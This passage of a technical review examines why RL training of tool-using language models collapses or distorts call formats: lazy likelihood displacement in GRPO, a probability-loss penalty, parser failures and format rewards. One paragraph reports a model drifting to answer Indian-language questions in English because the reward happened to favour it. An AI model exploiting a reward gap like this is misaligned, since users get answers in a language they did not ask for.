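Here $y$ is the text the model wrote in a correct attempt at question $x$, leaving out the search results. If $\Delta$ is close to zero or negative, training has failed to make the correct attempt more likely. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, and in the run they describe in most detail it had three phases:

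1. At first, the reward rose but the probability of correct attempts barely changed.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability fell slowly. The reward kept rising and the updates stayed a normal size.
3. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became enormous and the reward collapsed.

A correct attempt can lose probability because wrong attempts often contain much of the same text. For example, two attempts at a question about who won Australia's 2015 rugby league grand final made nearly identical searches and got the same documents, but "North Queensland Cowboys" was marked right and "North Queensland" was marked wrong. GRPO penalizes the wrong attempt's good search query along with its answer, which makes the correct attempt's query less likely too. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts found the same documents as a correct attempt.

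These downward pushes are strongest on improbable text. When training lowers the probability $p$ of a token, the push on its score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is nine times as strong at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 0.9$. Upward pushes follow the same rule, but after about step 80 the wrong attempts were less probable than the correct ones, which made the downward pushes relatively stronger. As probabilities fell, the downward pushes grew and lowered them further. Search results may make this worse, because they are unlike the model's own writing and the model gives lower probability to what it writes after them.

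To check this directly, Deng and colleagues took checkpoints from the run, applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time, and measured how likely the correct attempts were before and after. At checkpoints between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct attempts less likely on more than half of the questions.

The malformed output of Deng and colleagues' model also differs from that of Hao and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model, which concentrated its probability on one short, empty sequence. Deng and colleagues' model spread its probability over more and more possible words. When asked about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, it wrote a long passage of nonsense and broke the search format, and the software returned a reminder of how to search. The number of valid searches and the length of responses had stayed nearly constant before the collapse, so a developer watching only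 the tool initiation rate would have had no warning.

Entropy rose early, but it can also rise when training doesn't collapse. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a run in which the entropy of tool-call tokens spiked and then settled, and the model's multi-turn scores improved.

### A penalty for lost probability

Deng and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to the GRPO loss when an action in a good attempt becomes less likely. An action is one stretch of model text, such as a thought and a search query. For each token $k$, let $d_k$ be the fall in its log-probability:

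$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{\text{actions}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k d_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, d_k)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an action has three tokens with falls of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The total is 0.2, so the penalty applies, but it adds up only the falls of the two tokens that became less likely, which gives 0.4. If the third value were −0.5, the total would be −0.1. The action as a whole would have become more likely, so there would be no penalty.

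Without the penalty, the 3B chat model collapsed at around step 200. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it collapsed at around step 220, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ it was still stable at step 500. Across seven sets of questions, the penalty raised the 3B chat model's average accuracy from 33.6% to 44.1% and the 7B chat model's from 39.6% to 48.3%. The averages without the penalty come from the best checkpoints before collapse, so the penalty improved accuracy even compared with models that had not yet collapsed.

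The penalty could also preserve a bad habit. The 3B base model made only one search per question until Deng and colleagues weakened the penalty on its final answer. It then made more than two searches per question, and its average score rose from 36.0% to 44.0%. But Llama-3.2-3B, which had settled into answering without searching under ordinary GRPO, began to search once they added the penalty.

The remedy's success supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Other researchers blame the collapse on differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that computes updates, and a penalty on falling probabilities might limit that damage too. The original runs already had a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. Strengthening it until the collapse stopped would help show whether the remedy has to protect correct attempts specifically, or whether any strong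 limit on changes to the model would work.

The rule that software uses to recognise a tool call can also destabilise training. In some systems, the software runs a program only when the model writes a special marker after it. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, note that if the marker comes late or not at all, the software misses the call or picks up stray text. They instead ran code as soon as the model completed a properly formed block. Training stayed stable, though they also changed several other settings.

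Their results also suggest that not every failed call is damage. The share of programs that ran without error fell during most of training while accuracy rose, and 39% of correct answers on two competitions included at least one program that failed. The model could read the error message and try again, which it can't do if the software never recognises the call.

### Call format after training on mathematics

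All of these collapses happened during RL with tools, mostly in ordinary chat or base models. The collapses show that RL can break a call format, but not that RL without tools does. Both mechanisms depend on tool calls in the training attempts. A model working on algebra without tools writes hardly any call tags for RL to amplify, and no search queries for it to penalize when an answer is wrong.

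No published study seems to have compared the raw text of a model's tool calls before and after RL on mathematics alone. The closest evidence is that Magistral Medium's function-calling score stayed steady after RL on mathematics and programming. A large increase in malformed calls should have lowered that score.

A mixed training run shows how far the form of a call can shift. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, gave an experimental model 40 steps of RL. About 40% of the training problems were mathematics, and 12% were office tasks with tools. These are its BFCL version 4 scores:

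| Test items | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Multiple | 81.0 | 93.0 |
| Parallel | 69.5 | 0.5 |
| Parallel, with several functions to choose from | 80.0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-turn, basic | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| Overall | 53.8 | 51.2 |

The model's overall score fell slightly because it almost completely stopped making parallel calls, though it improved at most of these tasks. Its calls were still valid. It made one call where the test required two in the same message, and in 95 of the 96 cases that the researchers examined, it made the other on the next turn. They trace the habit to the office tasks, where a result followed every call, so the cause was again practice with tools rather than with mathematics.

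A separate run in the same project is a reason not to dismiss the risk from tool-free RL. In that run, RL raised the share of Indian-language questions that the model answered in English from 9% to 92%. The reward gave no credit for using the right language, and attempts in English happened to earn more. A call format that the reward ignores could drift in the same way if another way of writing earned more.

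### Calls written inside the thinking section

Reasoning models can also write a valid call in the wrong place. According to the documentation for the *qwen3 reasoning parser* in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, Qwen3.5 models may start a tool call without first closing their thinking block.

The software usually separates the thinking from the answer before it looks for tool calls, so if the closing thinking tag is missing, it treats the whole output as thinking and finds no call. vLLM now treats an opening tool-call tag as the end of the thinking, as it already did for Kimi K2.

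A call can still be missed if the model writes it inside the thinking block and then closes the block, because the documented code splits the text at the closing tag and leaves the call with the thinking. ZenoAFfectionate, a vLLM contributor, reported that valid calls from Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 were disappearing this way and proposed moving them into the answer before the search for calls begins.

Recovering these calls is also risky, because a model may write out a call while it is still deciding whether to make it. Software that runs every call in the model's thinking could delete a file that the model would have decided to keep. The documentation and the bug report establish that reasoning models misplace calls, but neither gives a rate or compares a model before and after reasoning training, so they don't show how common the fault is or which stage of training causes it.

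The placement of tool calls and results relative to the thinking can also affect the answer. *Lucy* (2025) gave Qwen3-4B the same calls and results in several layouts. The model answered 77.4% of questions correctly when everything was inside one open thinking block, but only 63.0% when a separate thinking block followed each call, and in that second layout it sometimes returned nothing. Testing two models with different layouts could therefore make a layout effect look like a difference in skill. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which strict validators reject correct calls only because thinking comes before them.

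### A format rule that could compete with tool calls

Tool-free RL does reward one kind of format. In *Magistral*, a response had to begin with a thinking block and contain no others. After that block, a mathematics answer had to appear in a box, and a programming answer had to include a code block. A response that broke any of these rules earned 0, and its answer wasn't checked. A response that followed them earned 0.1, plus 0.9 if its answer was correct.

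An agent, however, often needs to think again after a tool result. Under Magistral's rules, a response with a second thinking block would get no reward, even if its answer was right. A mathematics response that stopped after a tool call to wait for the result would also get none. Training could therefore teach the model that a final answer always follows the closing thinking tag. By contrast, *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* prompts the model to write a thinking block and then a tool call in the same reply, so its format reward encourages tool calls.

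The size of the format reward matters too. *RVPO* (2026) found that when GRPO added a small format reward to a larger one for correct tool calls, the model's format didn't improve until about step 25. Magistral's rule should have a stronger effect, because the model loses the whole reward for any format error.

Even so, Magistral's function-calling score did not fall, most likely because the training prompts offered no tools. The model would rarely have tried a call during training, so the rule would have penalized few calls, and prompts that list tools may be different enough that the model still calls them as it did before. The rule would be most likely to do harm in long tasks, where the model has to think again after each result, and Mistral doesn't say whether its internal test includes any. Researchers could find out whether the rule does harm there by training two copies of a model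 on the same mathematics problems, one with the single-block rule and one without, and testing both on long tasks.
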